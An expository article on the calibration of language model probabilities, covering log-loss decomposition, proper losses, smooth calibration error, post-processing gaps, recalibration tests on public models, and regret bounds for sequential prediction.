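# Calibration of language model probabilities and the conditions under which log-loss guarantees hold

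## Log-loss, calibration and how the two are related

A language model is a program, nowadays a large neural network, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Chatbots such as ChatGPT begin as language models. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, gradually adjusting the network to reduce log-loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow.

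A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Standard language model training never measures calibration directly, but log-loss splits exactly into parts, one of which is the loss due to miscalibration.

### From a context to the probability of a text

Given a context such as "The capital of France is", the network computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. A good model might put 0.9 on "Paris" and spread the other 0.1 over "a", "located", "not" and thousands of other tokens. To write text, software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

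The same numbers give a probability for a whole text. By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

q(y₁ y₂ … yₙ) = q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁) × … × q(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability a model gives a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, so if it gives three successive tokens 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, it gives the three together 0.09. Conversely, any distribution over whole documents determines the next-token probabilities. Predicting one token at a time therefore loses nothing statistically, but it can be computationally harder. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily produce such sentences by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that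 works from left to right has to factor the number, and it will fail once the numbers get big enough.

### Log-loss, entropy and KL divergence

The log-loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The log-loss is 0 for a token given probability 1, 0.69 nats for probability 0.5, 4.6 nats for probability 0.01, and infinite for probability 0. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-loss of a text is the sum of the log-losses of its tokens. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives the cross-entropy, the figure developers usually quote.

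Perplexity is e raised to the average log-loss. A model that assigns equal probability to ten tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 10. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki put the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. Such figures are hard to compare between model families because different data sets and ways of splitting text into tokens give different scores, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Dividing the total log-loss by bytes of text instead of tokens removes part of the problem.

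Log-loss has a floor, because text is not fully predictable. Write p(y | x) for the true distribution of the next token y after the context x: how often each token would follow if the source of the text could continue from x over and over again. This is an idealisation, since most contexts occur once. The entropy of p is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

which is the expected log-loss of a predictor that knows p exactly. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a certain event has none. The KL divergence

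KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

is the extra log-loss from predicting with q when outcomes follow p. Both fall out of the expected log-loss of q if one adds and subtracts Σ p log p:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Log-loss averaged over contexts equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence of the model from the data. A better model can reduce only the KL divergence.

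Nobody knows the loss a perfect model would have, and Pachocki lists this "unknown floor" among the drawbacks of perplexity as a metric. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a range of 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte for recent English web text. The 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of openly released research models, scores about 0.49 on the same text. On these figures, between about a third and a half of that model's loss is excess, and a much more precise estimate would require a better estimate of the floor.

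### Log-loss as a proper loss

A loss is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected loss by stating the true probability. For log-loss the proof takes two lines and the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1:

(expected loss of q) − (expected loss of p) = −Σ p log (q/p)

≥ Σ p (1 − q/p) = Σ p − Σ q = 0

When outcomes follow a distribution p, a forecast q has the lowest expected log-loss only if q = p, which makes log-loss *strictly* proper. Squared error, or the Brier score, is also strictly proper.

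Some reasonable-looking losses, such as absolute error, do not reward a forecaster for stating the true probability. If an event has a 60% chance and she states probability s, her expected absolute error is 0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.6 − 0.2s. This is smallest at s = 1, so she does best by claiming that the event is certain.

Log-loss is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities. Real models don't predict these exactly, and properness alone doesn't determine what kinds of errors they make.

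### Calibration on a given set of cases

In its full form, calibration concerns the model's whole list of next-token probabilities. Collect all the contexts in which the model outputs exactly the list q. The model is calibrated if, for every such list, the tokens that follow have the frequencies in q:

Pr(Y = y | the model outputs q) = q(y) for every token y

A language model is fully calibrated if, whenever it outputs a distribution q over the next token, the token that follows is distributed according to q. This is impossible to check directly, because with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens the model hardly ever outputs the same distribution twice. Researchers therefore test weaker versions. The most common considers only the top token and requires, for example, that when the model gives this token a probability of 70%, it comes next 70% of the time. *On the Entropy Calibration of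 Language Models* (2025) compares the average entropy of the model's distributions with its average log-loss. Full calibration implies that the two are equal, because when outcomes follow q, the expected log-loss is −Σ q log q, which is the entropy of q. A model whose average log-loss is higher than its average entropy is overconfident on average.

A forecaster's average forecast can match the overall frequency of events even if she is poorly calibrated. Suppose she states 90% for a hundred events, of which 50 occur, and 50% for another hundred, of which 90 occur. Her average forecast and the overall frequency are both 70%, but each of her stated probabilities is off by 40 percentage points. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the term global balance for the weaker property that requires only the overall averages to match.

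The usual summary number is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute the binned version, sort the predictions into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). In each bin take the gap between average confidence and the fraction correct, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |average confidence − fraction correct|

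Binning biases the estimate of calibration error, but the result is easy to interpret. With 15 bins and about 90,000 top-token predictions per model, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found small calibration errors, of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points for ten Pythia models and 0.6 to 1.3 points for thirteen base models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

These errors were also measured on 96 web pages, and calibration error is defined relative to the cases it is measured on. Aaron Roth, in the draft textbook *Uncertain*, writes it as a function of the predictor and the distribution of cases. If a model always gives its top token 70%, and is right 90% of the time on news and 50% of the time on chemistry, then on an even mix of the two it is right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated. If four-fifths of the cases are chemistry, it is right only 58% of the time and overconfident by 12 points, although neither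 the model nor its accuracy on either kind of text has changed.

### Splitting the excess loss

Let c be the calibrated version of a prediction q: the frequencies with which tokens really follow when the model outputs q. Put c in the middle of the KL divergence for a single context:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log (p/c) + Σ p log (c/q)

Now average over all contexts that received the same q. Within that group c and q are fixed and only p varies, and the average of p over the group is c, by definition. So the second sum averages to Σ c log (c/q), which is KL(c ‖ q). Averaging over everything gives

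excess log-loss = average KL(c ‖ q) + average KL(p ‖ c)

The first part is calibration error, in nats. The second is the loss added by giving the same prediction to contexts whose true distributions differ. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this the grouping term and show that it equals the information about the outcome that is in the context but missing from the prediction.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces a version of the idea for squared error to Sanders in 1963. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with extending it to proper losses in 1983. Both works use "refinement" for the sum of the grouping term and the entropy of the data.

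A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can still have avoidable log-loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado consider two equally common kinds of case, one where the event has a 90% chance and one where it has a 10% chance. Always stating 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the event occurs in half of all cases, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of case from the other. The log-loss is 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is unavoidable entropy, 0.368 is the grouping term and zero is the calibration term. A language model that ignored its context and always output the overall frequency of each token in the language would also be calibrated but unable to distinguish one context from another.

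The opposite failure is easiest to see with small numbers. A forecaster says 80% on ten yes-or-no questions, and six of the ten come true. Her average log-loss is

−0.6 ln 0.8 − 0.4 ln 0.2 = 0.778 nats

Restating 60% each time would have given 0.673. The difference, 0.105, is the KL divergence between 60% and 80%:

0.6 ln (0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln (0.4/0.2) = 0.105

That is the calibration part. The other 0.673 is the entropy of a 60–40 outcome, and we cannot tell from the ten results how much of it a better-informed forecaster could have avoided. Someone who knew in advance which six events would come true could have had a log-loss of zero. The record is also only weak evidence that she is overconfident, because ten questions are so few. If every event really had an 80% chance, independently of the others, six or fewer would come true about one time in eight.

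Replacing 80% with 60% is a remapping, which changes the stated number without re-examining the question. Berta and colleagues show that, in general, the calibration part of the loss is exactly what the best possible remapping would save, and that no remapping can reduce the grouping term. This gives a way to measure the calibration part. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to the outputs of 45 public models and scored them on held-out texts, where the corrections saved less than 0.34% of the log-loss. This saving is a lower bound on the calibration part, since a better correction might save more. Still, it suggests that the models' main shortcoming is missing information about the next token, and that their probabilities are about right for the information they have picked up.

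Low log-loss limits how miscalibrated a model can be, but the limit is too loose to explain why these models are calibrated. Neither part of the excess can be negative, so the calibration part is at most the whole excess. By Pinsker's inequality, an excess of ε nats per token then allows an average gap between stated and actual probabilities of at most √(ε/2), which is 10 percentage points at ε = 0.02. The Pythia model above has an excess of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 nats per token, assuming the estimated floor and about 4.7 bytes per token. The bound therefore permits gaps of 60 points or more, yet the measured top-token errors in that family are under 2 points. Something other than a low total must be keeping the calibration part small. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) look for an explanation in whether a smooth remapping of the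 outputs could still reduce the loss.

### What a guarantee can promise

All the quantities above, including log-loss and calibration error, are expected values over contexts drawn at random from one fixed distribution. Roth calls this the batch setting. A guarantee of this sort holds on average over that distribution, but it does not cover any single case or cases from a different distribution.

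In the sequential setting, the data need not come from a distribution. Cases arrive one at a time, perhaps from an adversary, and the forecaster must state a probability before seeing each outcome. No forecaster can guarantee a low loss, because an adversary could choose the outcomes by flipping coins. However, a forecaster can guarantee a loss nearly as low, on any sequence, as that of the best predictor in some comparison class. The difference between the two losses is called regret. If every predictor in the class predicts badly, a forecaster with low regret can still predict badly.

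A guarantee can also be stated as a set of tests that the model will pass. Calibration is one such guarantee, in which each test takes the cases with one stated probability and compares that probability with how often the outcome occurred. Adding tests for particular groups of cases, such as questions on one subject, gives the stronger property of multicalibration. Cao and Vempala study tests that read k consecutive tokens and the text before them, then output 0 or 1. A test's advantage is the difference between its average output on real text and on the model's text. If the model's excess log-loss is ε nats per token, no test has an advantage above √(kε/2). With ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.32 for ten tokens and 0.71 for fifty. At a hundred tokens it reaches 1, the largest advantage possible, and so gives no guarantee. Their main theorem avoids this limit by considering only tests that a network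 of limited size can run. For any window length, minimising next-token loss over large enough networks then yields, with high probability, a model that passes all of these tests to within a chosen margin.

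## When training on log-loss produces calibrated probabilities

A model trained to minimise a proper loss, such as log-loss, is calibrated when no remapping of its outputs would lower its expected loss. Training does not guarantee this. The true probabilities have the lowest expected loss and are calibrated, but developers minimise the loss over a limited family of models, which rarely contains the true probabilities, and the best model in the family can be badly miscalibrated. Many people nevertheless believe that minimising a proper loss is enough. Błasiok and colleagues cite the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, which gives this as the reason its logistic regression is calibrated by default.

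### A model that minimises log-loss and is miscalibrated

Logistic regression with a single input x gives an event the probability σ(ax + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function and a and b minimize log-loss. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, the event occurs half the time, and x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 3 when it occurs and between −3 and 1 when it doesn't. So the event never occurs if x is below −1, always occurs if x is above 1, and has a 50% chance in between.

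The true probability jumps from 0 to 50% and then to 100%, but a logistic curve rises gradually. With unlimited data, the best fit is a ≈ 1.45 and b = 0. This model assigns probabilities from 19% to 81% to cases whose true probability is 50%, and from 81% to 99% to events that are certain. On average, its probabilities are off by about 12 percentage points.

The same family contains a perfectly calibrated model, with a = b = 0, which always predicts 50%. Its log-loss is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.42 for the fitted model, so minimising log-loss selects the less calibrated of the two. Replacing every fitted probability between 19% and 81% with 50%, and rounding the others to 0 or 1, gives a calibrated model with an even lower log-loss of 0.35 nats. Logistic regression can't produce this model because its probabilities don't follow a logistic curve.

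### Perfect calibration means that no remapping helps

Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor of yes-or-no events is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its outputs lowers its expected loss. A remapping κ replaces each stated probability v with κ(v), and the outcome y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not.

Suppose the predictor is calibrated, and take all the cases in which it outputs v. The event occurs in a fraction v of them, so v gives the lowest expected loss on these cases, and replacing it with κ(v) can't reduce that loss. Averaging over v shows that κ doesn't lower the overall expected loss. Conversely, suppose the predictor is not calibrated, and let κ(v) be the actual frequency of the event when the output is v. Because the loss is strictly proper, replacing v with κ(v) lowers the expected loss wherever the two differ.

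This condition is a kind of local optimality, because it compares the predictor only with remapped versions of itself. A predictor that always gives the base rate meets the condition, even though its loss can be far above the minimum.

Some kinds of model almost automatically meet the condition that remapping their outputs can't lower the loss. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases into groups called leaves and gives each leaf one probability. Remapping its outputs only changes those probabilities, which training has already chosen to minimise the loss. But a remapping might send 70.1% to 20% and 70.2% to 90%, and we shouldn't expect a neural network to represent such jumps. For networks, Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only smooth remappings, which requires a smooth measure of calibration too.

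### Smooth calibration error and the post-processing gap

Expected calibration error can change sharply when the predictions change only slightly. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, one where the event always occurs and one where it never does. A predictor that gives 50% to both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 50.1% to the first kind and 49.9% to the second, its expected calibration error is 49.9 percentage points.

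Smooth calibration error avoids this. It is defined as

smCE = the maximum over η of E[(y − v) η(v)]

where E is the average over cases and η is any function with values between −1 and 1 that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that η(v) never changes by more than v does. The function η gives a weight to each stated probability. If it could be any function at all, the best choice would be +1 where the event occurs more often than stated and −1 where it occurs less often, and the maximum would be the expected calibration error. But a 1-Lipschitz function must give nearly the same weight to 49.9% and 50.1%, so in the example above smCE is only 0.0005. For a predictor that always states 60% when the event has a 50% chance, smCE is 0.1, the same as the ordinary error. Up to a constant factor, smCE equals the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated.

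The post-processing gap is how much the loss could fall if we remapped v to v + η(v), where η is again 1-Lipschitz and the new prediction stays between 0 and 1. For squared loss, Błasiok and colleagues prove that

smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 smCE

Both halves follow from expanding the square:

E[(y − v − η(v))²] = E[(y − v)²] − 2E[(y − v) η(v)] + E[η(v)²]

The remapping therefore reduces the expected loss by 2E[(y − v) η(v)] − E[η(v)²]. The first term is at most 2 smCE, and subtracting the second can only make the reduction smaller, which proves the upper bound.

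For the lower bound, choose any η allowed in the definition of smCE and let β = E[(y − v) η(v)]. Now remap v to v + βη(v), moving any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end, which never increases the squared loss. The saving is at least

2β² − β² E[η(v)²] ≥ β²

because η(v)² is at most 1. This holds for every η, including the one that makes β equal to smCE, so the gap is at least smCE².

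Neither constant can be improved. The predictor that always outputs 60% for coin flips has a gap of 0.01, exactly the square of its smCE. The one that outputs 49.9% and 50.1% has a gap of about 0.001, or twice its smCE.

The theorem covers only smooth remappings, and a remapping with a jump could reduce the loss far more. In the second example, sending 49.9% to 0 and 50.1% to 1 would eliminate the whole squared loss of about 0.25. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) shows that adding a little random noise to each prediction largely prevents this. If smCE is ε and the noise has size up to s, then no remapping of the noisy predictions reduces any of the proper losses considered there by more than a constant times s + ε/s. Setting s to √ε makes this bound a constant times √ε, so when smCE is low, even remappings with jumps gain little once the noise is added.

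### The version for log-loss

The same theorem fails for log-loss if we remap the probabilities themselves. Błasiok and colleagues consider two equally common cases, one where an event has a 10% chance and one where it has a 90% chance. Their example predictor gives the event a probability of ε in the first case and 1 − ε in the second. As ε goes to 0, smCE approaches only 0.05, but both the log-loss and the amount by which a remapping could reduce it go to infinity.

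The solution is to remap the logit, t = ln(v / (1 − v)). This is 0 for a probability of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%, and the sigmoid function turns it back into v. The log-loss becomes

ln(1 + eᵗ) − yt

which has slope v − y. The slope is always between −1 and 1, so changing the logit by a limited amount changes the loss by a limited amount. Logits are also the natural place to remap a neural network. The network computes them just before its final sigmoid or softmax, and a developer who adds layers normally puts them before that step.

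For log-loss, the post-processing gap is the most that the loss could fall if we added δ(t) to each logit, where δ is 1-Lipschitz and between −4 and 4. The matching calibration error is the maximum of E[(y − v) η(t)] over functions η that lie between −1 and 1 and change at most a quarter as fast as t. It is never smaller than smCE. The result is

2 error² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 4 error

The proof resembles the one for squared loss. The log-loss is convex in the logit t, with a second derivative of at most 1/4, so adding δ to t reduces the loss by at most (y − v)δ and at least (y − v)δ − δ²/8. Since δ/4 is one of the allowed functions η, the average reduction is at most 4 times the error. For the lower bound, let β = E[(y − v) η(t)] for any allowed η, and let δ = 4βη. The average reduction is then at least 4β² − 2β² = 2β².

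A post-processing gap of 0.02 nats thus limits the error to √(0.02/2) = 0.1. The formula is the same as in Pinsker's inequality, but it uses only the loss that a smooth remapping could remove, not the model's whole excess log-loss, which can be large even when the gap is tiny.

These theorems apply to yes-or-no events, such as the next token being "Paris" or a language model's top token being correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that calibration and local optimality are exactly equivalent for any way of sorting a model's outputs into groups, including by meaning.

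### Why large networks might meet the condition

Nobody has proved that standard training of a large network leaves a small post-processing gap. Błasiok and colleagues suggest three reasons why it might.

One reason training on log-loss may produce calibrated probabilities is that a network can smoothly remap its predicted probabilities with a few extra layers. If a remapping would noticeably lower the test loss, the developer could add the layers, train again and get a better model. Developers of leading models look hard for such gains, so there should be few left. This argument is informal, but a version of it is a theorem, which assumes that training finds the best model of each size. Suppose a developer trains a model, increases its size by enough to allow a remapping, and repeats until an increase lowers the average squared loss by no more than α. Because that loss lies between 0 and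 1, this takes at most about 1/α rounds, and the final model has a smooth calibration error (smCE) of at most √α.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing loss over networks of a given size usually produces nearly calibrated predictions, without a separate search for corrections. The paper tests a network's calibration with small networks of k nodes, which receive both the input and the prediction. If a network fails such a test by more than γ, a correction based on the test lowers its squared loss by more than γ² and adds only about k nodes. So if the best network of some size fails badly, slightly larger networks can have much lower loss. This can happen at only a limited number of sizes, because the lowest possible loss starts at no more than 1 and never goes below 0. For all but at most (k + 2)/α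 sizes, the network with the lowest loss therefore passes every test to within √α. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, at most 10,200 sizes are exceptions, and the tolerance is 0.1. The theorem doesn't assume realizability, and it extends to log-loss. It does require a network with nearly the lowest loss possible at its size, and it doesn't show that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds one.

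Another possible reason is a preference for simple models. Suppose that training minimises the loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, and that a smooth remapping adds at most 1 to that measure. If a remapping lowered the loss by more than λ, it would also lower the total, so training would have produced the remapped model instead. This proves that, for squared loss, the gap is at most λ and smCE is at most √λ. But developers don't usually minimise such a total explicitly. Many theorists suspect that gradient descent favours simple networks as if there were a complexity penalty, although nobody has identified what the penalty would be.

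The remaining suggestion is that a deep network may need only a simple update to its parameters to output a remapped version of its current predictions. If that update lowered the loss, gradient descent would probably have made it by the end of training. Błasiok and colleagues call this conjecture "informal and speculative".

Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove that gradient descent on finite data can make both smCE and the misclassification rate of a sufficiently wide two-layer network as small as desired, given enough data and training steps. But they assume that a clear margin separates the two classes, so that the inputs fully predict the outcomes in the training data. Their proof bounds the calibration error by the average of |y − v| on the training set, which is small only if the network is nearly certain of nearly every outcome.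 A language model could achieve that on ordinary text only by memorising it, since the next token is often uncertain even under the true probabilities. Their theorem for boosted decision trees doesn't need the margin, but it requires trees at least as deep as the number of input variables.

For language models, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned correction that would lower the loss. They have proved only weaker statements that support this. The assumption is still much more modest than assuming that the model has found the true probabilities.

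### Why it is the test loss that counts

The expected loss in these theorems is over the distribution on which we want calibration, so low loss on the training examples is not enough. A network that has memorised its training set gives every correct answer there a probability near 100%. No remapping of those probabilities would noticeably lower the loss, and the network is almost perfectly calibrated on that set. On new examples it may be just as confident but often wrong.

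In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier to tell cars from trucks, reusing the same 10,000 images. Early on, its expected calibration error was below 5 percentage points on both training and test images, even though it misclassified more than 20% of test images. With further training, its error on the training images fell towards zero, but it became overconfident on test images, where its calibration error rose almost to its misclassification rate. A model that received new images throughout training stayed well calibrated on the test set. Across several network designs, calibration error differed between training and test images by no more than the misclassification rate did. This pattern is empirical, and the paper doesn't claim that it always holds.

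*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) helps explain why image classifiers had a reputation for poor calibration. It compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large one was more accurate but much too confident. Late in the training of another 110-layer network, the probabilities got worse, as measured by log-loss on test images, while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%.

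Guo and colleagues corrected most of this miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen to minimise log-loss on held-out examples. The success of such a simple remapping shows that these classifiers were far from locally optimal on new images, although training had driven their loss on the training images close to zero.

Language models usually train on so much text that they process most of it only once or a few times. Training loss is then close to test loss, and a model that is nearly locally optimal on one should be nearly locally optimal on the other. By the same reasoning, repeating a small data set many times should worsen calibration.

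### A recalibration test on 45 public models

If base models are close to locally optimal, remapping their outputs should barely reduce log-loss on new text. In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with the same two-parameter remapping on 45 public models, ranging from 7 million to about 73 billion parameters. Ten were from Pythia, thirteen from Qwen, and eleven each from DataDecide and Delphi, two other families of openly released research models.

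The remapping changes only the probability p of the model's top token. It replaces p with

g(p) = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

and multiplies the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor, so that the total remains 1. With a = 1 and b = 0 nothing changes, while a value of a below 1 pulls p towards 50%. The change in log-loss for the next token is exactly the change in log-loss for the yes-or-no event that the top token is correct, so the test is a restricted measurement of the post-processing gap on logits.

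The researchers used the same 96 web pages they had used to measure calibration error. The pages came from an August 2026 crawl, which limits overlap with the models' training data. The researchers fitted a and b on half of the pages, measured the log-loss on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two losses.

The remapping reduced log-loss by between −0.003% and 0.044%. The negative figure is for the largest Delphi model, where the fitted correction made predictions on new text slightly worse. The largest reduction, about 0.001 nats per token, was for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. If that were its whole post-processing gap, the theorem would limit its calibration error on the top token to about 2 percentage points. The same researchers measured calibration errors directly in Pythia models, and all were below this limit.

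The actual gap could be larger, because two parameters can describe only a simple pattern of over- or underconfidence. The remapping also can't reveal errors in how the model divides probability among the other tokens. Suppose the model gives its top three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, when the true probabilities are 60%, 10% and 30%. The top token's probability is already correct, and the remapping can't reveal the error in the other two because it always keeps the second token three times as likely as the third.

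More flexible corrections revealed errors of this kind. For the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, a correction with a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary reduced log-loss about 34 times as much as the two-parameter remapping did, but the reduction was still only about a third of a percent of the total log-loss. For the largest Qwen model, the same correction reduced log-loss by about 0.02%.

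A correction to a whole vocabulary of many thousands of tokens is hard to fit, so a small reduction in log-loss may just mean that the fit was poor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also trained small models that predict one byte at a time and have only 256 possible outputs. They combined these models into ensembles and fitted a neural network to correct each ensemble's predictions. The correction removed about 0.6% to 0.7% of the estimated excess log-loss for the smallest models, with 0.8 million parameters, and less than 0.1% for the largest, with 170 million.

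A model can be calibrated on average over 96 web pages and still be miscalibrated on a particular subject. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model is calibrated on a given set of questions only if it is locally optimal on that set, not just on its training data as a whole. They consider this plausible when the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training data. Calibration is simple to check on multiple-choice questions because the answer is a single token such as "A" or "B". Base models' probabilities for these tokens are often calibrated.

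## Log-loss guarantees in sequential prediction

The results on local optimality concern cases drawn from one fixed distribution. When symbols arrive one at a time from an arbitrary source, a predictor can still guarantee low regret, meaning a total log-loss close to that of the best predictor in a chosen class.

### The mixture bound

Take a list of predictors p₁, p₂, … and give each a positive prior weight wᵢ, so that the weights add up to 1. By the chain rule, every predictor assigns a probability to each whole sequence. The Bayesian mixture assigns the weighted average of these probabilities:

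m(x₁ … xₙ) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(x₁ … xₙ)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, wⱼ pⱼ(x₁ … xₙ). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

total log-loss of m ≤ total log-loss of pⱼ + ln(1/wⱼ)

This completes the proof, which holds for every member j and every sequence because it does not depend on where the sequence came from. It also holds at every point in the sequence, since any prefix of a sequence is itself a sequence.

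The mixture predicts each symbol with a weighted average of its members' forecasts. It then multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the symbol that occurred, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose there are two members with equal starting weights, and over ten symbols one always gives 80% to the symbol that occurs while the other always gives 50%. The better member's weight rises from 50% to 99%. Its total log-loss is 2.23 nats and the mixture's is 2.92, so the regret is 0.68 nats, just under the limit of ln 2 = 0.69 that holds for any number of symbols.

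A mixture of 1,000 equally weighted predictors loses at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, more than the best of them. Over a million tokens, this is at most 0.0000069 nats per token, too little to notice in any reported loss. But the bound limits only the total, and the mixture can incur all of it on one token. Suppose the predictors agree until a point where 999 of them give the actual next token probability 0 and one gives it probability 1. The mixture gives that token probability 0.001 and loses 6.9 nats on it, though its average loss over the million tokens barely changes.

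The bound does limit how often this can happen. If one member gives probability 1 to everything that occurs, the mixture's total loss is at most 6.9 nats. Each time the mixture gives the true symbol a probability of 50% or less, it loses at least 0.69 nats, so it can do so at most nine times, however long the sequence is. The bound doesn't determine where in the sequence these errors occur.

Low regret doesn't imply calibration either. If every member of the class is overconfident, the mixture may be overconfident too. Adding copies of the members with remapped probabilities partly fixes this. With ten versions of each of 1,000 predictors, the class grows to 10,000, which raises the limit on regret by only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The mixture's loss is then close to that of the best remapped predictor. Guaranteeing calibration on every sequence requires different algorithms, which correct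 their forecasts as outcomes arrive.

### Compression and prequential evaluation

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It gives shorter codes to more probable sequences, and each code is at most two bits longer than the predictor's total log-loss in bits. Lower log-loss therefore means smaller files. This helps explain the mixture bound. To compress a file with the best of 1,000 predictors, one could first record which predictor it is, which takes about 10 bits, and then encode the file with it. The mixture needs no more bits than this, and the best predictor doesn't have to be known in advance.

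Whoever decompresses the file needs the same predictor that compressed it. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending it along with one gigabyte of compressed text would take far more space than sending the original text. Sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the trained parameters if they both start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes a batch of text with the current network and then trains on it. The receiver decodes the batch and performs exactly the same training step, so it has the same network as the sender for the next batch. The total code length is the sum of the losses on each batch before the network trained on it, so it includes the higher losses from early in training.

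In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging forecasters using only the forecasts they actually made and the outcomes that followed. He called this approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". It ignores how a forecaster arrived at her forecasts and what she would have forecast had things gone differently. She must forecast each outcome before she sees it, so memorising past outcomes can't improve her score on them. When developers train a language model on text that it sees only once, the loss they record on each new batch is a prequential score.

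### The smallest possible worst-case regret

The mixture bound depends on the prior weights, and one may ask whether some other predictor has a better worst case. Yuri Shtarkov found the optimum in 1987. For sequences of a fixed length, take the highest probability that any member of the class gives to each sequence, and divide by the sum of these maxima over all sequences:

q(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x) / C, where C = Σ maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

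The normalised maximum likelihood distribution, q, has a regret of exactly ln C against the best member on every sequence. Because probabilities sum to 1, any other distribution must give some sequence a lower probability than q does, and its regret on that sequence is larger than ln C. So no predictor has a smaller worst-case regret than q.

As a small example, the data are two coin flips and the class contains every possible bias. The highest probability any coin gives to two heads is 1, and the same is true of two tails. For one head and one tail in a given order, the highest is 0.25, from a fair coin. These maxima sum to 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, so q gives 0.4 each to HH and TT and 0.1 each to HT and TH. The regret is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 nats for all four sequences.

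For n flips the regret is close to ½ ln(πn/2), which is 3.7 nats for a thousand flips and 7.1 for a million. The regret per flip goes to zero as n grows, even though the class contains infinitely many coins. For a finite class of N predictors, C is at most N, so the regret, ln C, is at most ln N. It reaches that limit only if no two predictors assign positive probability to the same sequence. If all N predictors make the same forecasts, C is 1 and the regret is zero.

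Language modellers can't use q directly because computing it requires knowing the sequence's length in advance and summing over every possible sequence of that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token sequences. The mixture has a weaker worst-case guarantee, but it can predict one symbol at a time.

### When the true source is in the class

So far the guarantees concern only loss. To conclude that a mixture's probabilities are close to the true ones, we have to assume realizability: the sequence comes from some distribution μ, and μ is a member of the class. The mixture's expected regret against μ is then the sum, over all steps, of the expected KL divergence of its forecasts from the true probabilities, and the mixture bound limits this sum to ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of μ. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared difference between forecast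 and true probability is at most half the KL divergence. Therefore

expected sum of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w)

The right-hand side doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. For 1,000 equally weighted predictors it is 3.45. A forecast that is off by 10 percentage points or more contributes at least 0.01 to the left-hand side, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most 345 over the infinite sequence. In the long run the mixture's probabilities approach the true ones and become calibrated on that sequence.

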